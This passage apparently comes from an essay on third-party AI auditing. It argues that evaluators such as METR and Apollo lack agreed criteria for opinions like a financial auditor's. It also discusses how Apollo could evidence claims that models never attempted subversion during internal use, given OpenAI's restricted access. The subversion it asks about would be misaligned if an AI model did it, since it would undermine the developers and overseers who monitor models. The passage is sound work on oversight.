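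None of these arrangements yet supports an opinion like a financial auditor's. The evaluators have no agreed criteria for good monitoring or acceptable risk, and no common rule for how much evidence is enough. METR could still give an opinion on whether Anthropic kept a narrow commitment in its policy, such as assessing a model before staff use it internally. It has the access to do this, but it would need to gather evidence more systematically than an investigator who follows up whatever looks suspicious.

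Apollo's four claims are harder to confirm because each is about something that did not or would not happen. One clear case in the records would disprove the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. To support that claim, Apollo would need complete records and a reliable way to recognise an attempt, but OpenAI has restricted which models and periods Apollo can examine. If Apollo finds nothing, it could justifiably report that "we saw no attempted subversion in the records we examined", followed by a list of those records and the requests OpenAI refused.
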